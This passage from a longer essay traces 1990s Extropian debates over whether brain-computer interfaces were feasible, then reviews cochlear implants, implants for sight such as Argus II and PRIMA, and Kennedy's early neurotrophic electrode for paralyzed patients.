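The driver then asked whether the direct neural interfaces of science fiction were possible in theory. Sandberg said they were, but that "the big problem is doing something useful with the connection", because each brain is organized in a complex and individual way. If brains differ as much as he thought, a decoder trained on one person should work badly on another until engineers retrain it.

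In December 1997 another member asked whether Christopher Reeve, the paralyzed actor, might walk again by 2027 using chips that bridged his damaged spinal cord. In *Re: Brain on the Back of an Envelope*, Sandberg named three problems. The implant had to last in the body despite rejection, changes in the tissue and wear. Engineers had to make use of its signals. They also had to make enough connections, since the spinal cord contains millions of nerve fibres and he thought about 10% of them had to be connected to restore function.

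Even if there were only two million fibres, 10% of them would be 200,000, nearly 200 times the 1,024 electrodes on Neuralink's implant. Sandberg gave no source for the 10% figure, and a patient who regained useful movement through far fewer connections would show that the figure was too high.

He guessed that by 2027 researchers should have the know-how to repair a spinal cord, "or at least know why it can't be done". That qualification makes the forecast hard to prove wrong. He called good brain-computer interfaces much harder, and did not expect them to follow immediately from joining neurons to silicon. They would have to compete with other devices, and each user would face a "big threshold of pain, expense, time and effort" before the interface worked.

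In August 1999, Sandberg wrote in *Re: Partial Uploading* that the field seemed to be moving quite quickly, with better materials and with growth factors that drew nerve cells towards electrodes. He judged that it had roughly reached the level of controlling a grip or other gross movements. He expected amputees to volunteer for implants before other people, because they had more to gain and less to lose.

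### Whether the 1998 implant was the first

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wanted to build an AI more intelligent than people, reacted with more excitement. On 15 October 1998 he forwarded a press release from Atlanta about two incapacitated patients who could move a computer cursor using electrodes in their brains. In *Implant computer telepathy* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he called the implant an astonishing proof of concept and announced "the age of implants and computer telepathy". He also called it crude, noted that information travelled only one way, and thought it was still far from sending meanings between minds.

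He believed it was the first device to take information directly from a brain, and the first interface between neurons and silicon. According to *Implant Transmits Brain Signals Directly to Computer* (1998), an Associated Press report in the New York Times, the Emory University researchers who built it thought it was the first device to allow direct communication between a brain and a computer.

Taken literally, these claims are wrong. Scalp electrodes had been taking information from brains for years, and Wolpaw and colleagues counted up to six groups working on BCIs in 1995. In a sidebar to Branwyn's article, the reporter Zachary Margulis described a $1,000 product that picked up brain waves at the forehead and sent them by radio to a Macintosh. Margulis doubted that anyone could control a computer well this way, and forehead electrodes also pick up muscle activity. The product is therefore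 good evidence that brain signals were already being recorded, but poor evidence that people were using them to control computers.

The claim about silicon is also wrong. By 1993 the Stanford chip, an interface between nerve fibres and silicon, had recorded from nerves in rats' legs. Because those nerves were outside the brain, the chip does not refute the claim about the brain. Sandberg had told the list about such chips in 1996, and about a neuron connected to a transistor in 1997.

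Yudkowsky also wrote, incorrectly, that earlier nerve-stimulating devices had transferred no information. Cochlear implants had been transferring it for years. Branwyn cites a 1979 review in which people with implants scored higher on tests of lipreading and recognizing everyday sounds.

This earlier work doesn't rule out the narrower claim that the Atlanta device was the first implant inside a human brain to let a patient operate a computer. But researchers had needed years of work on scalp signals and animals to get that far. Rapid progress would have been a more reasonable forecast if the field had gone from nothing to human patients in 1998.

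The news worried one list member, who reasoned that if signals could leave the brain, signals sent into it could control a person from a distance. Bailey (1998), in *Re: Brain Implant Allows Thought Control*, replied that people can abuse any technology. Two years later, a message about an article by Kurzweil reported that scientists had steered a living leech from a computer.

### Yudkowsky's neurohacking, and AI as the faster route

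Yudkowsky's plans for enhancing people relied mainly on surgery. In *Re: Neurohacking*, Yudkowsky (1999) proposed reallocating neurons from one ability to another by constantly stimulating the favoured ability. Surgeons would adapt devices that already existed for conditions such as epilepsy. A person would gain in one ability and lose in another, which he described as "robbing Peter to pay Paul". Researchers could test the idea by stimulating a brain area for months and measuring which abilities improved and which declined.

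Robert Bradbury, another member, offered better than even money that adults would get the chance to do this by about 2010 to 2015. Yudkowsky replied "Too late" in a post of 4 August 1999. He thought a real gain in intelligence required starting with a child, ideally an infant, who would need at least ten years to become useful. Even if the work began the next day, the children might not be ready before the Singularity, the point at which greater-than-human intelligence transforms the world. Adults would adjust in only a few months, but he expected much less from them. By 2015, surgeons were not offering healthy adults any such operation.

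In *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*, from October 1999, Yudkowsky praised Kevin Warwick, whose arm implant had made him famous the year before. He called Warwick's "high-tech playfulness" the true spirit of neurohacking and the attitude people needed to face the future without panic. He made no claim about what the implant could do.

Despite this enthusiasm, Yudkowsky expected AI to arrive first. He argued in *Re: Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* in September 1998 that the first people with enhanced brains would simply build AIs, since "it's easier to design a new mind than untangle an evolved one". Vinge, by contrast, had argued that engineers could amplify human intelligence without first working out how to make a mind. Yudkowsky thought that basic improvements required untangling the whole mind, and that working only on its interfaces would produce "surface links to pocket calculators".

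In his July 2001 post *Re: Kosko on AI in L.A. Times*, he suggested that if nobody could translate between a brain and a computer, engineers could link two people's brains and let them learn to communicate while a computer monitored the traffic. He ended the post by saying that AI was still faster.

Others on the list wanted implants because they feared depending on AI. One member, den Otter, was surprised that so many libertarians were willing to put themselves at the mercy of a machine. He preferred uploading, or copying a mind into a computer. Brown (1999), in *RE: longevity vs singularity*, replied that uploading was much harder than its supporters realized and that these supporters should concentrate on neural interfaces. Brown argued that interfaces would increase intelligence sooner, and that people could then move into software gradually, much as Moravec had imagined.

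### Whether an implant could carry a thought

In the summer of 1999 the list discussed an attack from outside. In *Brain Implants*, a column in the July/August issue of Technology Review, Michael Dertouzos (1999) answered a young man who wanted to move large amounts of information in and out of his head. Dertouzos, who directed the Laboratory for Computer Science at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, supported implants that restore hearing, sight or movement, but called implants for downloading knowledge or exchanging thoughts "a lousy idea".

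His main technical objection was that engineers could pass simple electrical signals in and out of the body, but nobody knew where in the brain a surgeon should connect a chip to communicate a concept such as freedom. Childs (1999), in *MIT scientist says brain implants are a bad idea*, shared the column with the list and called its arguments feeble.

Bradbury had already written to Dertouzos, and he now posted the exchange. Bradbury (1999), in *Brain Implants & Technology Predictions*, argued that software would translate between the brain's representations and those outside it. He also thought people would have no choice about getting implants, because those with the fastest links would take over the new territory in the coming competition and anyone without an implant would not survive. He assumed that a fast link makes its user more capable, which was the point in dispute.

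Dertouzos replied that AI and the software techniques Bradbury had listed were not beginning to help researchers capture and transfer human concepts. He wrote that this might change, but nobody had yet seen a promising technology for it. He denied wanting to stop such research and hoped someone would prove him wrong.

Bradbury expected concepts to become much clearer once researchers had a finer map of neurons firing. Moss (1999), replying to him in the same thread, thought this underestimated the later steps. He believed that recording every neuron would be the easy part, making use of the data would be hard, and putting information into the brain would be harder still. He guessed that a computer mediating between two brains would need more than the power of a human brain. He still expected implants that repaired damage, increased speed and perhaps improved ordinary memory to become common.

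Later experiments could test the two sides of this dispute separately. If researchers can tell from recordings which concept a person has in mind, Dertouzos was too pessimistic about reading concepts from the brain. Bradbury's hopes also require that stimulation can give someone a concept they did not have before, which successful reading would not prove.

Dertouzos added that fast links would be undesirable even if they worked, because people joined by chips could not sustain a thought while everyone else's thoughts kept interrupting. He believed that speech and gesture are slower than thinking because evolution had produced a balance between contact and isolation. Moss considered this the only worthwhile argument in the column. Dertouzos offered no evidence for it, and the slowness of speech might just as well reflect the limits of the mouth and the ear. The argument also works only if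 users cannot filter the interface or switch it off, although Bradbury's letter had proposed filtering.

### Tools outside the body

The sceptics' other main argument was about demand. Sandberg's *Amplifying Cognition*, a talk given at the Extropy Institute's invitation, reviewed existing ways to improve memory and intelligence, from memory techniques to drugs. He used one himself, a program called the Remembrance Agent. It ran inside his text editor, compared the words he had just typed with his mail and notes, and suggested related documents.

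Programs like this suited wearables, computers that people carry in their clothing, with a small display near the eye. Sandberg thought wearables might be used to test interfaces for later implants, or might compete with the implants. He asked why anyone would undergo dangerous neurosurgery and lengthy training "when you can just buy a good wearable".

Alexander Chislenko, a transhumanist who had moved from Leningrad to Boston, gave the argument its most general form. In *Technology as Extension of Human Functional Architecture* (1997), he defined a functional cyborg, or "fyborg", as a biological system with external technological extensions. He classified tools by what they do for a person, regardless of where they are. He counted the notes for his own speech as a "functional implant" because they did part of the work of his memory, even though they were outside his body.

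He considered true implants the most difficult enhancements because the human body lacks clean internal interfaces where a part can plug in easily. The eyes, ears and hands are far more flexible. Engineers can also test and improve external tools separately from the body, and people can put them down when they do not need them. Throughout history people had therefore extended themselves from the outside, and he expected this to continue for a while.

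Chislenko also thought that people were already close to their maximum capacity for communication. He predicted that within a decade or two every home could have a video and audio link that delivered as much as a person can perceive, and that any further growth in traffic would be between machines. Fast internet connections and streaming video had reached many homes by 2017. If he was right about the limit, a faster link to the brain would give its user little, because the brain could not take in the extra information.

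Chislenko's definition does not settle whether implants are worth having. A person with a notebook and a person with a fast brain link would both be using technology to extend their minds, but one could still be far more capable than the other. His examples do establish the standard that an implant has to beat.

Sandberg's view had hardened somewhat by November 2000. In *Re: Cyborg Seeks Community*, he suggested that good wearables might block the development of brain-computer interfaces beyond medical use. Finney (2000), replying in the same thread, noted that small screens limited the usefulness of the phones and handheld organizers then on sale. He wanted a head-mounted display with a wireless internet connection, which would deliver far more information through the eyes.

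The following April, in *Re: Extropians in the field*, Emlyn (2001) returned to Branwyn's worry about obsolescence and asked who would want to be stuck with "the neuro-jack equivalent of Betamax", the video format that lost to VHS. He also saw little point in listening to the radio through a neural interface, since "ears work pretty well".

People with Parkinson's disease were already accepting electrodes deep in the brain to reduce a tremor, which contradicted Dertouzos's belief that nobody would have a chip put in their brain for anything less than a matter of life and death. Whether healthy people would accept an implant was still an open question.

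Sales of implants to healthy people would be the best test of Sandberg's argument about wearables. Until such implants exist, nobody can tell whether healthy people go without them because they are content with their phones or because no one sells an implant worth having. Sandberg kept to the argument after phones had improved. In an interview for IEEE Spectrum's *Q&A*, shortened for the magazine's January 2018 issue, he said that an implant that only supplies information would have to be a lot better than a smartphone.

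In September 2000, Yudkowsky wrote in *Re: MEDIA: Ray Kurzweil piece in Business 2.0* that the first person with a broadband connection to a computer could be worth any cost, because "sometimes one mind is enough", though two would be better. If he was right, a few enhanced people could have a large effect even without ordinary customers for the technology.

### Leitl's objection from nanotechnology

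Yudkowsky was replying to Eugene Leitl and agreed with everything Leitl said a useful link would require. Leitl wanted a couple of million devices permanently inside the skull, connected to a powerful computer that adapted to their signals. The user would also need intensive training and artificially increased plasticity, and major brain surgery would have to become as routine as filling a tooth.

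Bradbury was more optimistic. In *RE: Singularity?*, a September 1999 reply to Leitl, he wrote that existing brain implants clearly showed that links to external hardware were feasible, and that they needed significantly more bandwidth. Leitl considered the threshold for enhancing humans "terribly high" and anything short of uploading comparatively insignificant.

In April 2001, Atkins (2001) suggested in *Re: Extropians in the field* that neurosurgery could be avoided by making the connections with nanotechnology, or molecule-scale machines. Leitl (2001), replying in the same thread, found this funny and compared speculating about advanced brain implants to studying the molecular structure of a unicorn's horn. He argued that nanotechnology for use inside the body is much harder than nanotechnology for producing computing hardware in bulk, so anyone who could build the connections could already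 build enormously powerful computers. He did not expect biological people to survive that.

His reasoning depends on the order in which technologies arrive. In his July 1999 post *The race between Nanotechnology and AI*, he had estimated that gradually uploading a living brain would take between a million and a billion tiny machines inside the skull, a task he considered hard for people but trivial for an AI. He thought it would be much easier to evolve superhuman AI on computers built with the same nanotechnology.

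The weakest step in Leitl's objection is his unexplained claim that people would not survive mature nanotechnology. If they did survive, they might still want neural links, which an AI might even build. The objection also does not apply to a useful link that needs only thousands of electrodes, because surgeons could implant those without nanotechnology.

Nobody can fully test Leitl's argument, because the machines he had in mind have not been built, but the order of arrival can be tested by comparing how fast AI and links to the brain improve. In his April 2001 reply to Atkins, Leitl also predicted that, in the nearer term, wearables and displays that overlay information on the world would "become very big" because they required neither brain surgery nor molecular manufacturing. He expected little from recording without surgery, because the bit rates available from outside the skull were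 low, a physical limit that better engineering could not fully overcome.

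## Cochlear implants and the first implants for sight

Of the two devices that Kurzweil cited as precedents for a fast brain link, only the cochlear implant sent detailed information into the nervous system. Many hearing specialists had expected it to fail. In 1978, when about 20 people in the world had one, the physiologist Rainer Klinke declared, "From a physiological point of view, cochlear implants will not work." *Toward better representations of sound with cochlear implants* (Wilson, 2013) explains that specialists did not believe crude stimulation of many neurons at once could replace the cochlea, the spiral organ of the inner ear, with its more than 15,000 sensory hair cells and 30,000 neurons.

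Blake Wilson, an American engineer who helped prove them wrong, still calls this a good argument. The reason it failed for hearing matters because the same argument counts against links to the brain, where a few electrodes would have to stand in for far more cells.

### From microphone to nerve

Sound entering a healthy ear moves a membrane that runs the length of the cochlea. High notes move it most near the entrance and low notes near the far end. Hair cells along the membrane turn this movement into signals in the auditory nerve. In many deaf people the hair cells no longer work but part of the nerve survives, and an implant stimulates the nerve directly through a row of electrodes inside the cochlea.

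The microphone and the sound processor stay outside the head. According to Ward, a coil held against the scalp by a magnet sends both power and signals through the skin to a second coil underneath. Wilson (2015), in *Toward Better Representations of Sound with Cochlear Implants*, a dissertation with the same title as his essay, describes what a typical processor does with the sound:

1. A filter weakens strong components below 1,200 hertz (vibrations per second).
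2. More filters split the sound into bands. A processor with six bands might cover 300 to 6,000 hertz, with divisions at 494, 814, 1,342, 2,210 and 3,642. The top of each band is about 1.65 times the bottom, which follows the spacing of pitches along most of the cochlea.
3. In each band, a detector follows the rise and fall in strength, known as the envelope, and discards the faster vibrations. It usually follows changes up to 400 times a second. Most patients hear no further rise in pitch above about 300 a second, so finer detail would add nothing.
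4. The processor compresses the range of loudness. Everyday sounds span up to 90 or 100 decibels, but hearing through an electrode usually spans only 5 to 20.
5. The compressed envelope sets the strength of a train of current pulses, typically 1,600 a second, on one electrode. The lowest band goes to the electrode deepest in the cochlea and the highest band to the one nearest the entrance.

The pitch a cochlear implant patient hears depends mainly on where the current enters the nerve. Ward compares this to a piano, on which the note depends on which key the player presses, not on how fast.

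### Approval and results in the 1990s

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) first approved cochlear implants in 1984, for adults who were profoundly deaf in both ears, according to the American Academy of Audiology's *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (2020). It later approved them for children, at first only those aged two or older. The early devices had a single electrode. They made people aware of sounds and helped them read lips, but few users could understand speech by hearing alone. In 1988, a conference at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) concluded that even with the best devices, which had several electrodes, only about 1 patient in 20 could hold a normal conversation without lipreading.

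Some early processors sent only the features of speech that their designers thought mattered, such as the pitch of the voice, and often extracted them wrongly when there was background noise. Other processors sent continuous currents to all the electrodes at once, and the currents mixed inside the cochlea. In 1989, Wilson's team tried a strategy they called continuous interleaved sampling (CIS), which represents every frequency band instead of extracting features and stimulates the electrodes one at a time.

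The first comparison, published in 1991, involved seven people who did exceptionally well with the standard strategy. On every test, each of them either got their highest score with CIS or repeated a perfect one, as *New processing strategies for multichannel cochlear prostheses* reports. Wilson's team then tested people whose results with the standard strategy were more typical. The one who had done worst improved as follows:

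| Test, by hearing alone | Standard strategy | CIS |
|---|---|---|
| Two-syllable words | 0% | 56% |
| Words in easier sentences | 1% | 55% |
| Words in harder sentences | 0% | 26% |
| One-syllable words | 0% | 14% |

These people had used the standard strategy all day for more than a year and CIS for a few hours at most. In earlier studies, such a difference in practice had strongly favoured the familiar strategy, so the comparison probably understates the gain from CIS. Wilson attributes the gain to the whole combination of elements in CIS, many of which already existed, rather than just to stimulating the electrodes in turn.

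A panel with no stake in Wilson's invention reached a view similar to his. NIH's *Cochlear Implants in Adults and Children* (1995) counted more than 12,000 people worldwide who had gained some hearing from an implant. It concluded that most users with the latest processors would score above 80% on sentences with plenty of context, without seeing the speaker. Scores on single words were notably lower, and noise remained a problem. The improvement since 1988 was clearly large, but the figures don't give an exact rate because the earlier one was about conversation rather than a sentence test.

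The panel also found the devices safe and durable. The rate of major complications had halved to about 5% of adult operations, compared with 10% for pacemakers and defibrillators. After nine years, 95% of the implants of the most common model still worked. A brain link for healthy people would need to be at least this reliable, and the cochlear implant showed that electronics inside the body could be.

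A European trial of an implant with only eight electrodes followed 55 deaf adults for two years, without selecting them for good results. By the end, they recognized an average of 90% of the words in everyday sentences, and 46 of the 55 scored above 80%. On isolated one-syllable words, the average was about 55%, with scores from about 10% to nearly 100%.

### Why a few channels are enough for speech

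The cochlea lays out pitch in order, so an electrode near the entrance produces a high sound and one further in produces a lower sound. Engineers could therefore put the signals in roughly the right places, and surgeons didn't have to find particular cells or work out what each one meant. Vinge's optic nerve link, at 1 million bits per second, would have needed both.

Speech also remains intelligible after severe compression. Engineers had known this since the 1930s, when Bell Laboratories built the vocoder, a machine that reduces a voice to the changing strength of a few frequency bands. Zeng (2022), in *Celebrating the one millionth cochlear implant*, credits the vocoder with helping researchers design modern implants. Shannon, Zeng and colleagues (1995), in *Speech recognition with primarily temporal cues*, removed nearly all the pitch detail from recorded speech and replaced it with bands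 of noise that rose and fell in strength with the same bands in the original. People with normal hearing understood the speech well with only three bands.

Listeners fill in much of the rest from their knowledge of the language, which is why people in the European trial did so much better on sentences than on single words. A user who hears half of the sounds in "she poured the tea into a cup" can guess others from the context, which is missing when "cup" is spoken alone.

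Eight electrodes, each delivering 1,600 pulses a second, produce 12,800 pulses a second in total. Even at one bit per pulse, that would be about 1,000 times the 13 bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate for speech. An implant can therefore lose or blur much of the signal and still convey the words.

The brain also learns to use the signal. Average scores in the European trial kept rising for about a year, and Wilson argues that changes in the ear or nerve would have been much faster. One exceptional user of a different implant, with 16 channels, did about as well as six students with normal hearing on every test in quiet. The user fell behind only on difficult sentences with several people talking in the background, and still got at least 77% of the words right. Wilson stresses that such users have to concentrate hard to do what hearing people do without effort.

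The NIH panel found that adults who had been deaf since before they learned to speak generally gained little speech recognition from an implant, although many liked hearing the sounds around them. Children deaf from an early age did much better if they received an implant before the age of six. An adult brain can adjust to a rough version of a signal it once received, but it struggles to learn a sense it never had. This gives some support to Vinge's idea that a truly new channel would have to be in place while the brain was developing.

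### Current spread and the number of useful electrodes

William House, who had implanted some of the first patients, defended single-electrode implants long after most of the field had abandoned them. Ward reports that House argued deaf people have lost many of the nerve cells that a row of electrodes is supposed to reach. House had also found that closely paired electrodes needed more current than a single one before the patient heard anything. He took this as evidence that the electrodes stimulated more than the cells next to them.

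House had a commercial interest in the question, because he had founded AllHear, which sold a single-electrode device. He was wrong about which kind of implant worked better. The NIH panel noted that people with single-channel devices rarely understood speech without a set of choices to pick from. He was right about the crosstalk, though, since the electrodes lie in fluid some distance from the nerve and the current from each one spreads over a broad stretch of the nerve.

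Researchers can measure the effect by testing speech recognition as they turn on more electrodes. One of Wilson's patients had 22 electrodes and could reliably tell any two apart when they were stimulated one at a time with a pause between them. But the patient's scores on consonant tests stopped improving after three electrodes in quiet and four in noise. Garnham and colleagues found similar limits in 11 people with 12 electrodes each. By 2015, according to Wilson, nobody had benefited from more than eight channels in any test. By some measures, normal hearing has more than 20 channels over the same range of pitches.

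Current spread is the most likely explanation, but it does not fully account for a patient who can tell all 22 electrodes apart. Wilson suspects that overlapping pulses interfere when they follow one another rapidly, as they do in speech, but calls this speculation.

Extra electrodes can even make speech harder to understand. A team at Vanderbilt University in Nashville used scans to find electrodes that lay far from the nerve cells and switched some of them off. Four patients then recognized 22 to 44 percentage points more of the words in sentences with background noise. Other patients gained less or nothing, so these gains are not typical.

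Manufacturers could easily add electrodes to a cochlear implant, but not channels that the user could hear separately. This is the implant's most important technical result for predictions about brain links.

### Cochlear implants in 2026

More than a million people now rely on cochlear implants, according to the Acoustical Society of America's *Looking beyond speech recognition to evaluate cochlear implants* (2025). This is over 80 times the number in 1995. Speech recognition with a single implant has improved far less. Wilson compares the 55 people in the European trial, implanted in the mid-1990s, with 310 patients in Hanover in the 2000s and patients at Vanderbilt implanted between 2011 and 2014. The later groups had newer processors and often more electrodes, yet each group recognized about 55% of one-syllable words on average. Zeng likewise finds that recognition in quiet has not improved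 since the early 1990s, and puts the average for sentences at 70% to 80%.

Implant users' understanding of speech in noise has improved somewhat. In a trial that Wilson describes in a chapter on implant design, 51 people switched to a faster sound-processing strategy with up to 16 channels, and their average score for sentences in noise rose from 47% to 61%. By then they had also had three more months of practice, which may explain part of the gain.

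Larger gains have come from combining an implant with natural hearing in the other ear or with a second implant. Fifteen people who still heard low notes in the other ear scored 54% on one-syllable words with the implant alone and 73% when they used both ears. That increase was larger than the one from two decades of better processors. A second implant helps people tell where sounds come from and follow speech in noise.

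Results still vary greatly between patients. When Wilson's team compared CIS with the older strategy, differences between patients accounted for 85% of the variation in word scores. Surgeons still struggle to predict who will do well. *Early Spectral Resolution Predicts Later Speech Recognition in Adult Cochlear Implant Recipients*, a February 2026 study, cites data in which up to 42% of adults with implants expressed some regret about getting them.

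Music remains the clearest weakness of cochlear implants. A melody depends on small differences in pitch, which a handful of broad, overlapping channels cannot convey well. *Multi-Level Perception Systems in Fusion of Lifeforms*, a January 2026 review, reports that users still have marked trouble with music, pitch and noisy places, and attributes this to current spread and the small number of distinct channels. Zeng suggests moving the electrodes into the auditory nerve or stimulating the nerve with light, either of which might excite smaller groups of cells.

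Most people who could benefit from a cochlear implant do not have one. *Trends in Adult Cochlear Implant Access and Uptake Across Ten Years* (D'Haese, Van de Heyning and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 2.5% of profoundly deaf people worldwide had one in 2019, and no more than 20% in most rich countries. The lead author works for an implant manufacturer, and the team pieced together some of the numbers from internet searches. Still, the estimate suggests that even a proven neural implant spreads slowly. The reasons include cost, fear of surgery and doctors who do not refer their patients, and the first two would apply at least as strongly to healthy people considering a brain implant.

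### Points of light from the visual cortex

Early implants for sight bypassed the eye and stimulated the visual cortex, at the back of the brain. Electric current there makes a person see phosphenes, small spots of light at particular places in the field of view. Researchers hoped to build pictures from these spots, as a stadium scoreboard does from light bulbs. In the 1960s, Giles Brindley of Cambridge connected 80 electrodes to miniature radio receivers and implanted them in a blind volunteer, who saw phosphenes.

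Brindley's electrodes lay on the surface of the brain. *Feasibility of a visual prosthesis for the blind* (Schmidt, Bak and colleagues, 1996) described the next step, an experiment at NIH with fine electrodes inside the cortex. The researchers implanted 38 electrodes in a 42-year-old woman who had been blind for 22 years, and 34 of them produced phosphenes. Most needed less than 25 microamperes (millionths of an ampere), while surface electrodes typically need milliamperes. The phosphenes moved when she moved her eyes, and they ranged from pinpoints to the size of a coin at arm's length. Some were coloured.

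Electrodes half a millimetre apart produced separate phosphenes, but those a quarter of a millimetre apart usually did not. As in the cochlea, packing electrodes more tightly eventually stopped adding detail, but the limit came at a much finer spacing. The experiment lasted four months. Maguire (1999) reports in a slide presentation on implantable computers that the volunteer recognized letters made of phosphenes.

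William Dobelle, an American researcher who ran his own company, implanted 64 electrodes on the surface of a blind man's brain in 1978. *Artificial vision for the blind by connecting a television camera to the visual cortex* (2000) describes how he connected them to a computer and a small camera mounted on a pair of glasses. The computer picked out the edges of objects and showed them as phosphenes. The man could read two-inch letters from five feet away, an acuity of about 20/400, meaning he had to be 20 feet from something that a person with normal sight can make out from 400. He saw only a narrow area of scattered dots, but this helped him find his way around.

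Dobelle's report shows that electrodes can keep working in the head for more than 20 years. It is weaker evidence of how useful the vision was, because it describes one highly practised man and comes from the inventor, who hoped to sell the system.

At the University of Utah, Richard Normann's group planned to use fine electrodes in larger numbers. Their array had 100 silicon needles, each 1.5 millimetres long, in a square 4.2 millimetres across. A pneumatic tool drove it into the cortex through a small hole in the skull. The group wanted to use such arrays to show a blind person scenes from a camera, and suggested that the same array, placed in the brain's movement areas, could be used to control a wheelchair.

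Gerald Maguire, a professor of computer communications in Stockholm, wanted to use the Utah array in people who could see. One of his diagrams showed an implanted computer connected to the visual cortex between 2005 and 2015, and his timeline included a "neural windowing system" that would display computer windows directly in the brain. He argued that the implant did not need to copy natural vision. A user could recognize the letter A without seeing phosphenes in the shape of an A, because people can learn new codes, as they learn Morse. This avoids Vinge's problem of matching the brain's own wiring. But a code learned symbol by symbol would probably be slow, and a sighted user could read a screen instead.

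In January 1999, Sandberg gave the Extropian list a less hopeful account, saying that the Utah researchers he had met at a conference seemed to "have a hard time getting things to work". He thought they had chosen a very hard problem, whereas a German group working on the retina had chosen one that was "merely hard".

### The retina and the optic nerve

In many kinds of blindness, the light-sensitive cells of the retina die but other retinal cells survive and still connect to the brain. A retinal implant can stimulate the surviving cells and leave the remaining processing to the visual system, much as a cochlear implant does for hearing. It also avoids brain surgery. A group from MIT and Harvard, whom Maguire quotes, did not expect to have a suitable device within five years, and their caution proved justified.

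Very few researchers have tried the optic nerve, the route Vinge suggested. In 1998 a Belgian team wrapped a cuff with four electrical contacts around a blind volunteer's optic nerve, which has about a million fibres. The volunteer saw phosphenes when the team stimulated the nerve.

The American company Second Sight began selling the Argus II, the first retinal implant to reach the market, in Europe in 2011 and in the United States in 2013. It had 60 electrodes and a camera on a pair of glasses. Users typically saw flashes and patches of light that helped them find a doorway or follow a line, and some could slowly read very large letters. In 2022, IEEE Spectrum reported that Second Sight had stopped supporting its implants, leaving more than 350 people with obsolete devices in their eyes. The Extropians who worried about being stuck with an outdated implant had foreseen this problem, although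 Argus II users had not chosen the device for convenience.

PRIMA, from the Californian company Science Corp., is the most successful implant for sight so far. It treats a form of macular degeneration that destroys the centre of the retina, leaving people unable to read or recognize faces. Surgeons place a chip two millimetres square, with 378 pixels, beneath the damaged area. Special glasses capture the scene and project it onto the chip in near-infrared light. They can also enlarge text. Each pixel turns the light into current, and the chip needs no wires or battery.

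The main trial, which the New England Journal of Medicine published in 2025, gave the implant to 38 people. 财联社's *脑机接口迎重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report on the European launch, reports that 84% said they could read letters, numbers and words, and that 80% had a meaningful improvement in acuity after a year, with no loss of natural sight. The 80% includes an estimate for six people who were not measured at one year. Of the 32 who were measured, 26 improved.

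The trial had no control group, and some of the improvement came from magnification, which ordinary electronic aids also provide. But these people had lost the part of the retina that people normally use to read, and the chip gave them a form of vision there. Science Corp. (2026) announced in October that the benefit had lasted three years.

PRIMA, Science Corp's vision implant, received European approval in 2026, and the company planned a few dozen implants that year and about 200 in 2027. *Science Corp raises $400m for its PRIMA vision implant* (Stan, 2026) reports that the $400m will pay for expansion in Europe and preparations for a launch in the United States.

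The same data rate can be much more useful for one sense than for another, as PRIMA and the cochlear implant show. If PRIMA's glasses refresh the image 30 times a second and each pixel is either on or off, the chip receives about 11,000 bits per second, roughly 1% of the figure Vinge gave for the optic nerve. This is close to the 12,800 pulses per second of an eight-channel cochlear implant. Many people with a cochlear implant can hold a conversation, whereas PRIMA's users read enlarged text a little at a time. A few frequency bands preserve most of what matters in speech, but a few hundred pixels can show only a small or coarse piece of a scene.

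Researchers have continued to develop visual cortex implants for people whose eyes or optic nerves cannot carry a signal. *Visual percepts evoked with an intracortical 96-channel microelectrode array* (Fernández, Alfaro and colleagues, 2021) describes a test of the Utah group's plan in a blind woman in Spain. During the six months she had the array, she could identify some letters and the edges of objects. In 2022, a team led by the Illinois Institute of Technology implanted 400 electrodes in the visual cortex of its first volunteer. In 2025, Neuralink was preparing human tests of its own cortical implant, Blindsight.

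These devices have more electrodes than Dobelle's, but users still see spots of light. Turning on several electrodes together does not reliably merge the spots into shapes, which suggests that the scoreboard model of the visual cortex was too simple. Cells there respond to edges, movement and other features as well as to position.

### How good a precedent hearing was

The cochlear implant was a fair precedent for several things that sceptics doubted in the 1990s. It showed that electronics could stay connected to human nerves for years, that the nervous system could use an artificial signal, and that engineers did not have to copy a sense organ in detail. Klinke's objection failed because he counted the cells that the implant could not reproduce instead of asking how little information the brain needed. Dismissing a brain link simply because the brain has billions of neurons risks the same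 mistake.

Wilson concludes that a surprisingly sparse signal may restore a great deal in other implants too, but that the quantity and quality of information probably have to pass a threshold before the brain can do much with it. CIS took cochlear implants past that threshold for speech, but most users have not reached it for music. Implants for sight have reached it only for limited tasks such as reading.

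The cochlear implant is much weaker evidence for a general link. Its designers had an ordered row of nerve endings, a signal they could measure with a microphone, and patients who already knew a spoken language. Researchers understood the code of the visual cortex less well, and in 30 years of work their patients went from recognizing letters made of phosphenes to identifying some letters and edges. Facts and ideas would be harder still because, as Dertouzos argued, engineers have no layout of concepts to follow as Wilson followed the layout of pitch.

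Peter Fromherz, a German scientist, was the first to connect a single neuron to a transistor. In a 1997 passage that Maguire quotes, he nevertheless called the problems of joining brains and computers so enormous that nobody could predict whether it would ever happen.

The best result with a cochlear implant did not exceed ordinary hearing, so the implant's success provides little evidence about whether a healthy person could gain the additional channel Vinge had in mind.

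The history of the cochlear implant also tests Kurzweil's expectation that brain links would improve exponentially along with computers. Processors became far more powerful between 1995 and 2014, but the average user did not get better at recognizing one-syllable words, because the connection between the electrodes and the nerve limited what users could hear.

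## The first brain implants in paralyzed patients and the researchers' own forecasts

Cochlear implants and implants for sight carry signals into the nervous system. Philip Kennedy, an Irish doctor and inventor who had settled in Atlanta, wanted to bring signals out, so that people who could neither move nor speak could operate a computer. He began designing an electrode in 1986. Ten years later, he and Roy Bakay, a neurosurgeon at Emory University, started implanting it in paralyzed patients. In October 1998, Yudkowsky welcomed their device as the start of an age of implants.

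### An electrode that nerve fibres grow into

Fine wires in the cortex tend to lose the neurons they record from, because the brain moves and the wires do not move with it. Kennedy's solution was the neurotrophic electrode, a hollow glass cone that nerve fibres grow into and hold in place. According to Mokienko's *Brain–Computer Interfaces with Intracortical Implants for Motor and Communication Functions Compensation* (2024), the cone is 1.5 millimetres long and 0.1 to 0.4 millimetres wide, with two insulated gold wires inside. It also held substances that encourage nerves to grow. Protein's *The Think Tank*, a press account, reports that the team extracted these from the patients' own knees.

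The first signals appeared a few weeks after the operation and became stable within one and a half to three months. The wires pick up the impulses that the fibres carry through the cone, without touching the fibres themselves. Neurons send fibres into the cone at random, so each patient had to find out by trial and error which thoughts changed the signal.

An amplifier and a radio transmitter under the scalp sent the signals to a computer, and a coil outside the head powered them, so no wires passed through the skin. The team gave each patient two electrodes because, as GTRI's *Operating a computer with neural signals* explains, operating a computer takes two steps. One electrode would move the cursor. The other, ideally in a brain area that controls a different part of the body, would select whatever the cursor had reached.

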